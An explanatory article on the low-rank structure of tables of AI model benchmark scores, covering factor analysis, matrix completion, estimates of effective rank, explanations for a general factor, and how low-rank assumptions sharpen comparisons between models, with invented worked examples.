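# Low-rank structure in model-by-task evaluation data, and when it makes benchmark comparisons more precise

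## What does it mean for a table of model scores to be low rank?

Evaluating AI models on a set of tasks produces a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a score in each cell. The table is low rank if a few hidden numbers for each model, and a few for each task, are enough to reproduce every score, exactly or nearly. A model's results on some tasks then help predict its results on others, so an evaluator can compare two models on one task with fewer tests than they would need using that task alone.

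A single task often has too few questions to show which of two models is better. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), covers 57 subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 56 of them, from college physics with 91 questions to professional law with 1,534. If a model answers 60% of the physics questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 91), or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that it contains the true value in 95% of repetitions, extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from about 50% to 70%. A four-point gap between two physics scores is therefore too small to show which model is better. Even on a few thousand questions,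 a 2-point gap can often be explained by chance, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons.

But the evaluator usually has much more data than two physics scores. Xie and colleagues had results for 4,272 models in all 56 subjects. A per-task estimate for physics uses only the physics questions, while a low-rank estimate also uses the other 55 subjects, on the assumption that a few factors connect them all.

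The data come in two kinds of table. A score matrix has tasks or whole benchmarks as columns, and many of its cells are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled one from public sources in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, with 84 models, 133 benchmarks and scores in only 23.3% of the cells. A question-level matrix has single questions or prompts as columns, so a cell often holds only "right" or "wrong". Xie and colleagues' matrix had 13,232 columns. Human votes between two models' answers are a different kind of data, because a vote compares two cells without measuring either.

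### One factor, then two

Suppose four invented models have strengths of 8 (A), 6 (B), 5 (C) and 4 (D), and four tasks have weights of 6 (maths), 10 (coding), 8 (law) and 11 (writing). Each model's score on a task is its strength times the task's weight.

| | Maths | Coding | Law | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 80 | 64 | 88 |
| B | 36 | 60 | 48 | 66 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 24 | 40 | 32 | 44 |

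Strength is a latent factor, which means a hidden quantity. Each model has a level of it, and each task has a weight on it. The rank of a table is the smallest number of latent factors needed to compute every cell exactly. This table has rank 1, so each row is a multiple of every other row, and a missing cell can be computed from the rest. For example, if A's maths score were missing, we could compute it from the coding scores. A scores 80/60 of what B does on coding, and B's maths score is 36, so A's maths score is 36 × 80/60 = 48. Strength is also a general factor because all its weights have the same sign, so the models are in the same order on every task.

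A single factor is too rigid for most purposes, because it rules out a model that is weaker overall but better at maths. We can allow for such a model by adding a second factor, a leaning towards technical work, with levels −1, 2, 0 and 1 for the four models and weights 5, 4, −2 and −5 for the four tasks. We again multiply each model's level by each task's weight, then add the results to the first table.

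| | Maths | Coding | Law | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43 | 76 | 66 | 93 |
| B | 46 | 68 | 44 | 56 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 29 | 44 | 30 | 39 |

The rank is now 2, and B beats A at maths while losing everywhere else. If we hide A's maths score again and apply the one-factor rule to A and B, we get an estimate of 51 using the coding scores, 69 using law and 76 using writing. All three estimates are wrong and put A ahead of B at maths.

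With two factors, the maths column must be a fixed mixture of two other columns, say p times coding plus q times law. Row B gives 46 = 68p + 44q and row C gives 30 = 50p + 40q, so p = 1 and q = −½. These values also fit row D (44 − 15 = 29). For A, the mixture gives 76 − 33 = 43, which matches the actual score and leads to the right verdict.

Blythe, Theran and Kiraly (2014), in *Algebraic-Combinatorial Methods for Low-Rank Matrix Completion with Application to Athletic Performance Prediction*, use the general version of this rule. In a table of rank r, every square block of r + 1 rows and columns has determinant zero (the determinant is a number that is zero when one row is a mixture of the others), so a single unknown cell in the block can be calculated from the rest. Because real cells are noisy, the method averages the answers from many blocks, giving more weight to the more reliable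 ones. Models of higher rank predicted missing times better than the standard one-factor formula in data on about 400 British runners over ten distances.

### Ordering and counting the factors

In matrix notation, the score table is T = UV′. Each row of U lists a model's levels, each row of V lists a task's weights, and the prime mark means that V's rows and columns are swapped. Each score in T is the sum of the model's levels multiplied by the task's corresponding weights. For model A on coding, this is 8 × 10 + (−1) × 4 = 76.

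The two lists are not unique, because one can blend the two factors into two new ones, adjust the weights to match, and get the same table. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extracts eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks and gives them names such as "Domain QA". The data determine such factors only up to a rotation, so the names describe one choice of factors among many that give the same predictions for the cells.

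The singular value decomposition removes most of this freedom by making the factors perpendicular to one another and listing them from largest to smallest. Their sizes are called singular values, and the rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The second table above has singular values of 212.8, 19.7, 0 and 0. Keeping only the first k factors gives the rank-k table closest to the original, measured by squared error.

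Shortening the list of factors can reverse a comparison between models, even when the factors dropped are small. In the invented table, the first factor accounts for 99% of the sum of squared scores. But the one-factor table gives A about 50 points in maths and B about 38, when the true scores are 43 and 46. The information the evaluator needs to see that B scores higher in maths is in the remaining 1%.

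A low-rank table has fewer free numbers to estimate. With m rows, n columns and rank r, it has r(m + n − r) of them, a classical formula that Király and Tomioka (2012) take as their starting point in *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion*. Each row has r levels and each column has r weights, which gives rm + rn numbers, and r² is subtracted because the factors can be blended in that many independent ways without changing the table. The four-by-four example at rank 2 has 12 free numbers instead of 16, which is a small reduction. The 84-by-133 matrix of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, which they find to be approximately of rank 2, has 430 instead of 11,172, and it contains 2,604 scores from which to estimate them.

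### Noise and bias

No measured table is exactly low rank. A few factors may only approximate the true scores (those that unlimited testing would give), because some models are good at one task in a way that doesn't carry over to any other. Each measured score also has its own sampling error, and a table of independent random errors has full rank. A small singular value in real data can therefore reflect a specialised skill or noise, and an analyst cannot tell which from its size alone.

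How much of a score counts as noise depends on what the score is meant to estimate. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a given benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents. Under the first definition, a model that has answered every question has no question-sampling error. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) uses this definition, while the physics calculation above used the second.

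The error in an estimate comes from variance and bias. Variance is the estimate's average squared distance from its own mean over repeated samples. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so the standard error of 5.1 points in the physics example means a variance of about 26. Bias is the gap between the estimate's mean and the truth. If an evaluator assumes one factor for the second invented table, the estimate of A's maths score will be near 50 however many questions the models answer, a bias of 7 points. This is misspecification bias, which remains even with unlimited data because the true table does not have the assumed rank.

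The average score on a randomly chosen set of a task's questions is an unbiased estimate, but its variance is large when the task is small. Low-rank estimates accept some bias to reduce the variance. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) warn in *CollabEval* that simply replacing missing scores with predicted ones can greatly reduce the variance and still give a worse estimate, if the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

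### Votes and right-or-wrong answers

The arithmetic so far added and multiplied scores directly. Votes and single answers have only two outcomes, so statisticians instead use the factors to compute a number z, then convert it to a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This function turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and −2 into 12%. The number z is called the log-odds, and it is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

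On Arena, a public website, a user sends a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model makes the chance that A wins the logistic function of A's score minus B's, so a model that leads by one unit is expected to win 73% of votes. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) apply Bradley-Terry task by task in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*. (A tensor is a table with three or more dimensions.) They assume that the hidden scores form a low-rank matrix because, they argue, a few abilities such as reasoning, coding and following instructions drive most of the performance. The votes depend only on differences between models' scores on the same task. Raising every model's coding score by ten units would not change any model's chance of winning, so Li and colleagues fix the level by making each task's scores sum to zero.

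For right-or-wrong answers, the corresponding tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. Its two-parameter form, which Xie and colleagues use within each subject, sets the log-odds of a correct answer to aθ + d, where θ is the model's ability, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and d is how easy the question is. With one ability per model, the table of log-odds has rank at most 2, because ability is one factor with weights a, and d is the weight on a second factor that equals 1 for every model. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) makes the same observation about the simpler Rasch model, which uses ability minus difficulty. Tolochinsky and colleagues use a more general version, which gives each model and each question a short list of numbers whose products add up to the log-odds. Fisch and colleagues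 point out that this version can represent interactions between models and questions that item response theory may miss.

Whether a table of scores is low rank can depend on the scale. Huang and Gu (2026), in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, note that when the log-odds are low rank, the table of probabilities generally is not. For example, under the Rasch model, three models with abilities −2, 0 and 2 facing three questions with difficulties −2, 0 and 2 produce a log-odds table of rank 2 and a probability table of rank 3. An analyst who counts factors in raw percentages can therefore find more factors than there are underlying abilities.

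### Two origins, and two conditions

Factor analysis, the older source of the idea, began with the psychologist Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904), which tabulated the correlations between pupils' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics, telling musical tones apart, and music. If one common factor lay behind all six, the correlations of classics with the other four subjects would be a constant multiple of those of French. The ratio is nearly constant, at 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for tones and 1.11 for music. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only through a common function. He also found that two Latin exercises had something in common that they did not share with two French ones, an exception that calls for a second factor. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone extended the method to several factors.

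Matrix completion estimates a table's missing cells by assuming the table has low rank. It grew out of problems such as recommending films, where each customer has rated only a few titles. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that most n-by-n tables of modest rank r can be recovered exactly from on the order of n^1.2 × r × log n randomly chosen cells, far fewer than all n² when n is large. Their method picks the table with the smallest sum of singular values among those that match the known cells. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, lowered the requirement to roughly the number of free parameters in a rank-r table times the square of log n.

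These theorems rest on two conditions. One is incoherence, which means that no single model or task dominates a latent factor. Candès and Recht give the extreme case of a table with a 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. It has rank 1, but someone who sees a random 90% of its cells will see only zeros one time in ten. In evaluation data, the equivalent is a task that only one model can do. For a single factor, coherence on the model side is the number of models times the largest share that any one model has of the factor's total squared levels. In the invented table, model A's share of the main factor is 45%, so the coherence is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. It would be 1 if all four models had equal shares and 4 if one model made up the whole factor.

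The other condition is random observation, meaning that every cell has the same chance of being known. Without it, the position of the known cells can matter more than their number. Király and Tomioka show this with a three-by-three table of rank 1 with five known cells. If the second model has run only on the second task, and no other model has run on that task, then no known score connects the second model to the other two, and infinitely many completions fit. If the five cells instead form a connected pattern, they determine all nine. Public score tables do not meet the condition. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in their own table.

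## How close to low rank are real evaluation results, and why?

In most published analyses of benchmark scores, a single factor accounts for between half and nine tenths of the variation among models. Studies agree far less on how many further factors there are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos treat their table as rank 2, Maimon and colleagues extract eight factors from theirs, and other studies find only one factor that stands out from noise. Because sampling error gives measured tables full rank, analysts estimate an effective rank, meaning the number of factors large enough to matter. This estimate depends on the method used as well as on the models and benchmarks in the table.

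### Measuring effective rank

The most common measure is the share of variance each factor explains. To calculate it, an analyst subtracts each benchmark's average from its column, computes the singular values, and divides each squared singular value by the sum of all the squares. Statisticians call these factors principal components. Without the subtraction, the first component would mostly reflect that some benchmarks are easier than others. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and found that differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. In the invented two-factor table of the previous section, subtracting the averages lowers the first component's share from 99% to 92%.

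A component's share of variance is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be in random data, and in a small table it can be large by chance. Parallel analysis estimates this by shuffling each column separately, which leaves only chance correlations between benchmarks, and recomputing the components thousands of times. It keeps a real component only if it is larger than 95% of its shuffled counterparts. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this to seven models and five benchmarks, and in 5% of the shuffled tables the first component accounted for more than 58% of the variance. An older rule keeps every component that accounts for more variance than an average benchmark, and it tends to keep too many when there are few models. Parallel analysis can keep too few, because a small but real factor will not stand out from noise in a table with few rows.

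Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A value near 1 means that one component dominates. The stable rank is the reciprocal of the first component's share, so a share of 86.5% gives a stable rank of 1/0.865, or 1.16. It therefore adds no evidence about a second factor.

For filling in missing scores, the most relevant measure is the prediction error on hidden scores. The evaluator hides some known scores, completes the table at rank 1, 2, 3 and so on, and sees which rank predicts the hidden scores best. The weakness of this test is that the best rank depends on the amount of data. Each extra factor adds numbers to estimate, and if the scores are few and noisy, the errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of including a factor that really exists.

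### One strong factor and some weaker ones

Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran the hidden-cell test on their 84-by-133 table using Soft-Impute, a method that alternates between filling the gaps and keeping only the largest factors. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks for both raw scores and log-odds. Rank 2 also worked best on log-odds when they removed a group of newer models and predicted those models' scores from older ones. This is good evidence that two factors work best for prediction from this table, but weaker evidence that only two exist, because the table averages about 20 scores per benchmark and some benchmarks have as few as eight. A fuller table might support a third factor.

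The other evidence comes from blocks of the table with no gaps. In a block of 7 models by 10 benchmarks, the first component accounts for 86.5% of the variance and the first two for 95.0%. In a block of 6 models by 13 benchmarks, the figures are 89.6% and 95.9%. Both blocks are too small to have a high rank. Subtracting the column averages removes one dimension, so the rank can be at most 6 in the first block and 5 in the second. By a rough calculation, pure noise in tables of these shapes would put about 40% of the variance into the first component and 60% to 65% into the first two.

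The first factor is clearly real when compared with those baselines. The second adds only 8.5 points in one block and 6.3 in the other, and one general factor plus noise could easily produce a second component of that size. The complete blocks are therefore much better evidence for one strong factor than for exactly two. The case for the second factor depends mainly on the hidden-cell test.

Larger tables also have a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The first component holds 75% of the variance, compared with about 15% for random data, and parallel analysis kept no other factor. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It fills in each missing score from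 the five most similar cases. The first component holds about half the variance, the second is borderline when compared with random data, and the rest look like noise.

Two studies retained more factors. One is Kearns (2025), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Parallel analysis retained five factors, partly because with thousands of models even a minor factor explains more variance than factors from shuffled data.

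Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors for their 60 models and 44 tasks by combining the older rule described above with a requirement that the factors explain at least 85% of the variance. The factors were fairly stable, rotating by less than 14 degrees when the researchers left out 30% of the models. But some of the factors are weak. The largest task weight on the sixth factor is 0.38, so it accounts for at most 0.38², or about 14%, of any task's variance.

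Earlier studies covered models that are now old, and their results varied in the same way. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor among 591 models on 12 benchmarks, though later accounts put its size at either 66% (Krakauer) or 85% (Zeng and Papailiopoulos). Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components of standard benchmarks to predict performance on other tasks. When Kearns applied this method to the BIG-Bench Hard data, the first component always explained at least 73% of the variance.

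### Why the percentages differ

| Source | Models × benchmarks | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 × 5 | 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 7 × 10 | 86.5% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 × 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 × 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | at most 39 benchmarks, gaps filled in | about 50% |

The figures in the last column do not all measure the same thing. Principal component analysis divides up the total variance, including each benchmark's own noise. Factor analysis first removes the variance unique to each benchmark, and Kearns's 72% is a share of what remains. For example, if the factors together explained 80% of the total variance, that 72% would be about 58% of the total.

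The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of benchmarks. If K benchmarks all vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, that share is ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for forty. A short list of benchmarks therefore makes the general factor look stronger, although the correlation matters more.

That correlation depends on which benchmarks and models the analyst includes. Epoch AI has published pairwise correlations for benchmarks that each share at least five models with every other benchmark in the set. The median rank correlation is 0.73, which by the formula would imply that the first component explains nearly 75% of the variance. In Epoch AI's component analysis, it explains only about half. That analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023 and included visual tasks, games and tests of operating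 a computer. A narrower range of models and a wider range of tasks should both lower the correlations.

The scale of the scores can also affect how much of the variance the largest factor holds. In Kearns's analysis, it held 72% of the shared variance when the scores were raw percentages. When the scores were converted to log-odds and adjusted for guessing, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. Noise also lowers the largest factor's share, which is one reason why question-level matrices, where each cell is a single answer, have a higher effective rank than matrices of averages.

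### The same factors under other names

A different choice of factors can make a general factor disappear without changing any scores. The invented table in the previous section had two factors, strength and technical leaning. We can replace them with their sum, which we'll call technical skill, and their difference, which we'll call verbal skill, and adjust the weights to match. Model A, with strength 8 and leaning −1, now has a technical skill of 7 and a verbal skill of 9. Model B, with strength 6 and leaning 2, has a technical skill of 8 and a verbal skill of 4.

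| | Maths | Coding | Law | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 6 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Technical leaning | 5 | 4 | −2 | −5 |
| *or* Technical skill | 5.5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Verbal skill | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Model A's maths score is 7 × 5.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 43, as before, and every other cell is also unchanged. One analyst could report that a general factor explains nearly everything in these sixteen numbers, while another could report two distinct skills from the same data.

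This is partly why Maimon and colleagues report eight skills where others report one general ability. They used Varimax, a rotation designed to give each factor large weights on a few tasks and small weights on the rest. This tends to split a general factor into several factors. When they instead applied principal component analysis to the same table, the components after the first matched their factors only loosely.

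Analysts also disagree on what the second factor is. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, coding and long documents are at one end, and competition maths and web-search agents are at the other. In Epoch AI's table, agents that carry out office and computer tasks are at one end, and vision and advanced maths are at the other. A colleague of the Epoch AI analyst suggested a simpler description, "it's Claude". The five models highest on that factor are all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's. Four of the five highest models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor are also Claude models. The two tables share some data, so this is not an independent replication, but it suggests that the second factor is more than noise. The factor may reflect what a company chose to train for as much as a kind of ability.

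Sparse data make the choice of factors harder still. A four-factor Bayesian extension of Epoch AI's capability index in 2026 used a table that was only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Repeated runs produced two different sets of factors. They converged on one set only after the analysts added the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as non-experts on every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed some models and human groups differently from the rest on one factor. Another factor consisted mainly of old question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on recent models, so it partly reflected when people ran the tests.

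The choice of factors doesn't change a low-rank estimate of a missing score, but it does affect claims such as "model A has better reasoning than model B", where "reasoning" is the name of a factor.

### Explanations for the general factor

Benchmark scores could rise and fall together for several reasons. The most natural explanation is that the benchmarks draw on a common capability. For example, a model that can follow a long argument will do better in maths, law and coding.

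Overlapping benchmarks can give a table low rank for an uninteresting reason, because tests with similar questions are bound to agree. Zeng and Papailiopoulos guarded against this by keeping one version of each benchmark and one setting of each model. Figures from Epoch AI suggest that overlap is not the main cause. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

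Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for the leaderboard data, from a single factor to separate abilities for each benchmark, and preferred one with a general factor plus a factor for each benchmark. Some pairs of questions were still more closely related than this structure could explain. Some of the flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark labels only partly describe what the questions have in common.

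A related problem is that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models, so four thousand such entries contain much less information than four thousand separately trained models would. Hardy and colleagues warn that this makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the results towards the dominant model families.

Model size is a more serious alternative to shared capability as an explanation for the general factor. Larger models do better on almost everything, so a table containing both small and large models will have a general factor that follows size. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for each model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rose steeply and consistently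 with size, while most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly rose.

The results only partly support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. Three quarters of the average correlation remains after adjusting for size, and size accounts for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor (an R² of 0.47). When the analysis uses log-odds and includes size, two more equal factors replace the dominant one. But the structure is nearly the same when the analysis uses log-odds and leaves size out, so the change of scale seems to explain most of the difference. Large models may also score higher on many tasks because size makes them more capable in general, so size and capability are not really competing explanations.

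Release date has a similar effect. Krakauer found that a linear trend over time accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. Removing the trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, which still leaves a strong general factor.

Companies' development practices could also produce a general factor, because they train on overlapping internet text and all try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability governs many tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI treats the Claude factor as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

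Which explanation is right matters for prediction. If the contingent explanation is right, the pattern holds only as long as developers keep spreading their effort in the same way. A company that stopped working on maths could release a model whose maths score fell well below the score predicted from its other results.

Evaluation results may also be close to low rank for a purely mathematical reason. Udell and Townsend (2017) argue in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* that large tables can be nearly low rank even without a small set of meaningful causes. Their simplest case gives each row one hidden number α and each column one hidden number β, both between −1 and 1, and makes every cell a smooth function of the two. A Taylor series writes that function as a sum of powers of β, each multiplied by something that depends only on α. Each term is therefore a row number times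 a column number, which is one factor. If no derivative of the function exceeds M, the first K terms reproduce every cell to within 2M/K!. With M = 1, five terms leave an error of at most 2/120, or about 0.017, regardless of the table's size.

A single ability can therefore look like several factors, as in the earlier Rasch example, so a small component may not reflect a distinct skill.

In their broader result, Udell and Townsend show that for tables with many hidden numbers per row and column, the number of factors needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. But with an allowed error of a tenth of the largest singular value, their most basic theorem gives a nontrivial bound only for square tables with roughly 87,000 or more rows. The score matrices in this section have at most a few thousand rows and 133 columns, so the general theorem cannot explain why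 they are close to low rank. Neither result explains why a single factor should be so much larger than the others.

Shared capability, size and date are the best-supported explanations for the low-rank structure, but the data don't separate them cleanly. An evaluator who only wants to fill in missing scores for existing models doesn't need to separate them.

### Models from the same month

A general factor can be strong across several years of models but weak among the models an evaluator wants to compare. Suppose each score is a model's general level plus a part specific to the task, and the specific parts have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the general levels of models from several years have a standard deviation of 20 points, the general level accounts for 20²/(20² + 6²), or 92%, of the variance. Among only the leading models from one month, the general levels have a standard deviation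 of perhaps 5 points, so the share on the same tasks falls to 5²/(5² + 6²), or 41%.

For two models with the same general level, the general factor predicts equal scores on every task. In this example, the actual gap between them on any one task has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points.

Epoch AI cautions that its correlations between benchmarks depend on the range of models covered. Its data for METR's Time Horizons benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that some of these might rank differently on different benchmarks.

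Krakauer's study examines narrower periods. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. The "fall of G" in the study's title refers to this drop in the share of variance, while average scores rose from 59% to 80%. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specialising in different designs and training methods, and argues that release dates cannot explain it because each period is so short.

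There are simpler explanations. The first period lasted thirteen months and the second only six, so models in the second had less time to diverge in general level. Higher average scores also leave less room for models to differ on easy benchmarks, and each period has only seven models, which is very few. On a set of four benchmarks, the share drops further to 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, but that group has only four models, too few for parallel analysis. No second factor stood out from noise in any of the groups that Krakauer could test.

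Krakauer also finds signs of trade-offs between skills. With the first component removed from the 19-model table, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is a product of the arithmetic, since removing an equally weighted general factor from five benchmarks with completely unrelated specific parts would leave an average correlation of −1/4. The pattern around that average is more informative. MATH (competition problems) still correlates with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) at 0.59, and grade-school arithmetic correlates with writing short programs at 0.53. The same two pairs have the highest correlations when Krakauer removes only the time trend. Two models of equal overall strength could well differ in which of these pairs they do better on.

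Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard models by the general factor, after adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it had been trained. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of the models in question stayed within the top tenth. But only one of the roughly forty models in the original top 1% remained there.

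## How does a low-rank assumption make a comparison more precise?

A low-rank estimate can be more precise than a per-task estimate because the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the others, so combining scores cancels part of it. Suppose ten tasks, including maths, all measure the same ability with the same weight. Each model then has the same true score on every task, and the evaluator has measured that score ten times, with independent errors of variance s². The per-task estimate for maths uses one measurement, so its variance is s². The average of all ten is also a valid estimate of the maths score, and its variance is s²/10.

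Real tasks put different weights on several factors, and an evaluator has to estimate those weights from the same noisy scores. We can calculate how much of the gain remains in a simple case where the table is complete, the true scores have exactly rank r, and every cell has independent noise of variance s². The numerical examples for this case are illustrations, not published results. Most of them use 30 models, 10 tasks and rank 3, which are the dimensions of the Arena table that Li and colleagues analysed.

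### Errors that a low-rank table cannot contain

Noise can change a 30-by-10 table in 300 independent ways, one for each cell. Most of these changes raise the table's rank. For example, adding five points to one cell of the invented one-factor table raises its rank from 1 to 2. Restricting the estimate to rank 3 removes errors that would push its rank above 3.

The errors that remain are those that small changes in the models' levels or the tasks' weights could also produce. These changes form the tangent space, the set of small changes that, to first order, keep the rank the same. Its dimension is the number of free numbers in the table, r(m + n − r) for m models and n tasks, which here is 3 × (30 + 10 − 3) = 111. Independent noise of equal variance has the same variance in every direction, so on average 111/300, or 0.37, of the variance across the table's 300 entries remains.

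The qualifier "to first order" is needed because levels and weights multiply. In the one-factor table, model A has a level of 8 and coding has a weight of 10, so the true score is 80. If the evaluator estimates them as 8.1 and 10.1, the estimated score is 81.81. The error in the level contributes 1.0 of the 1.81 difference, the error in the weight contributes 0.8, and the product of the two errors contributes 0.01. The tangent space includes the first two contributions and leaves out the third, which is negligible as long as the errors are small.

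To write this as a formula, let Z be the table of errors. Take the factors from the singular value decomposition, and scale them so that the squared levels on each factor add up to one, and likewise the squared weights. U now holds the scaled levels and V the scaled weights. The matrix P_U = UU′ takes a column of 30 numbers, one per model, and keeps only the part that is a mixture of the three columns of levels. P_V = VV′ does the same for a row of 10 numbers and the task weights. Candès and Recht give the part of Z that lies in the tangent space as

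P(Z) = P_U Z + Z P_V − P_U Z P_V.

The first term contains the errors that a change in a task's weights could produce, and the second contains those that a change in a model's levels could produce. The third term prevents errors that fit both descriptions from being counted twice.

### Leverage

The amount of noise left in a cell depends on the leverages of its model and its task. A model's leverage is its share of the total squared levels on each factor, summed over all factors. In the one-factor table, model A had 45% of the squared levels, so its leverage was 0.45. A task's leverage is the same sum for its weights. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. The models' leverages add up to r, and so do the tasks', so the average is r/m for models and r/n for tasks, or 0.1 and 0.3 in the 30-by-10 table.

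Call the model's leverage u and the task's leverage v. The estimated cell is a weighted sum of all the measured cells. To find the weights, apply P to a table that has a 1 in the chosen cell and zeros elsewhere. The variance of the estimate is s² times the sum of the squared weights. Since P is a projection, this sum equals the weight on the chosen cell itself, and the formula for P gives that weight as u + v − uv. The variance of the cell therefore falls from s² to

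s²(u + v − uv).

With u = 0.1 and v = 0.3, the factor is 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.03 = 0.37, the same as the average over the whole table. The standard error falls to √0.37 ≈ 61% of its former size. A per-task estimate would need about 2.7 times as many questions per task to reach the same standard error.

The leverage v reflects error in estimating the model's three levels from its ten scores, and u reflects error in estimating the task's three weights from the scores of 30 models. Adding models reduces only u, so the factor would not fall below 0.3 even with thousands of models. Doubling the number of models to 60 would lower the average factor from 0.37 to 0.335, while doubling the number of tasks to 20 would lower it to 0.235.

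Some cells gain much less precision than the average. If an unusual model has a leverage of 0.5, the variance on a typical task is multiplied by 0.65, so the standard error falls by only 19%. If a task has a leverage of 1, one latent factor affects only that task. The other tasks contain no information about that factor, so the low-rank estimate is no better than the per-task estimate. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, warn that a small average error over a table can hide large errors for a few models or tasks. One badly estimated score near the cut-off can change which models are in the top ten.

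### The gap between two models

When an evaluator compares two models on one task, the per-task estimate of the gap has variance 2s² because both scores are noisy. The low-rank estimate has variance 2s²(w + v − wv), where v is still the task's leverage and w is half the squared distance between the two models' rows of U. Xia and Yuan (2019) derive a version of this result for incomplete tables in *Statistical Inferences of Linear Forms for Noisy Matrix Completion*. Their example, a website deciding which of two films to recommend to a user, is the same problem with rows and columns swapped.

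If the two models have average leverage and unrelated profiles (perpendicular rows of U), then w = 0.1 and the factor is again 0.37. Suppose each score has a standard error of 5 points and the estimated gap is 10 points. The standard error of the gap is 7.1 points with per-task estimates and 4.3 points with low-rank estimates. The gap is therefore 1.4 standard errors with per-task estimates, which chance could easily explain, and 2.3 with low-rank estimates, which excludes zero from a 95% confidence interval.

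If the two models have identical profiles, w is zero and the factor falls to 0.3. An error in the task's weights then changes both scores by the same amount and cancels out of the gap. Leading models often have similar profiles, so the formula predicts slightly more precision for them, assuming that they differ only through the shared factors. If one of them has a real strength on this task alone, the estimate removes most of it along with the noise.

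The gain shrinks as the rank rises or the number of tasks falls. The illustration below shows how much the standard error of a gap falls for 30 models, again with average leverages and unrelated profiles.

| | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 | 34% | 50% | 66% |
| Rank 3 | 20% | 39% | 59% |
| Rank 5 | 0% | 24% | 48% |

With five tasks and rank 5, every possible table satisfies the assumption, so it excludes no errors.

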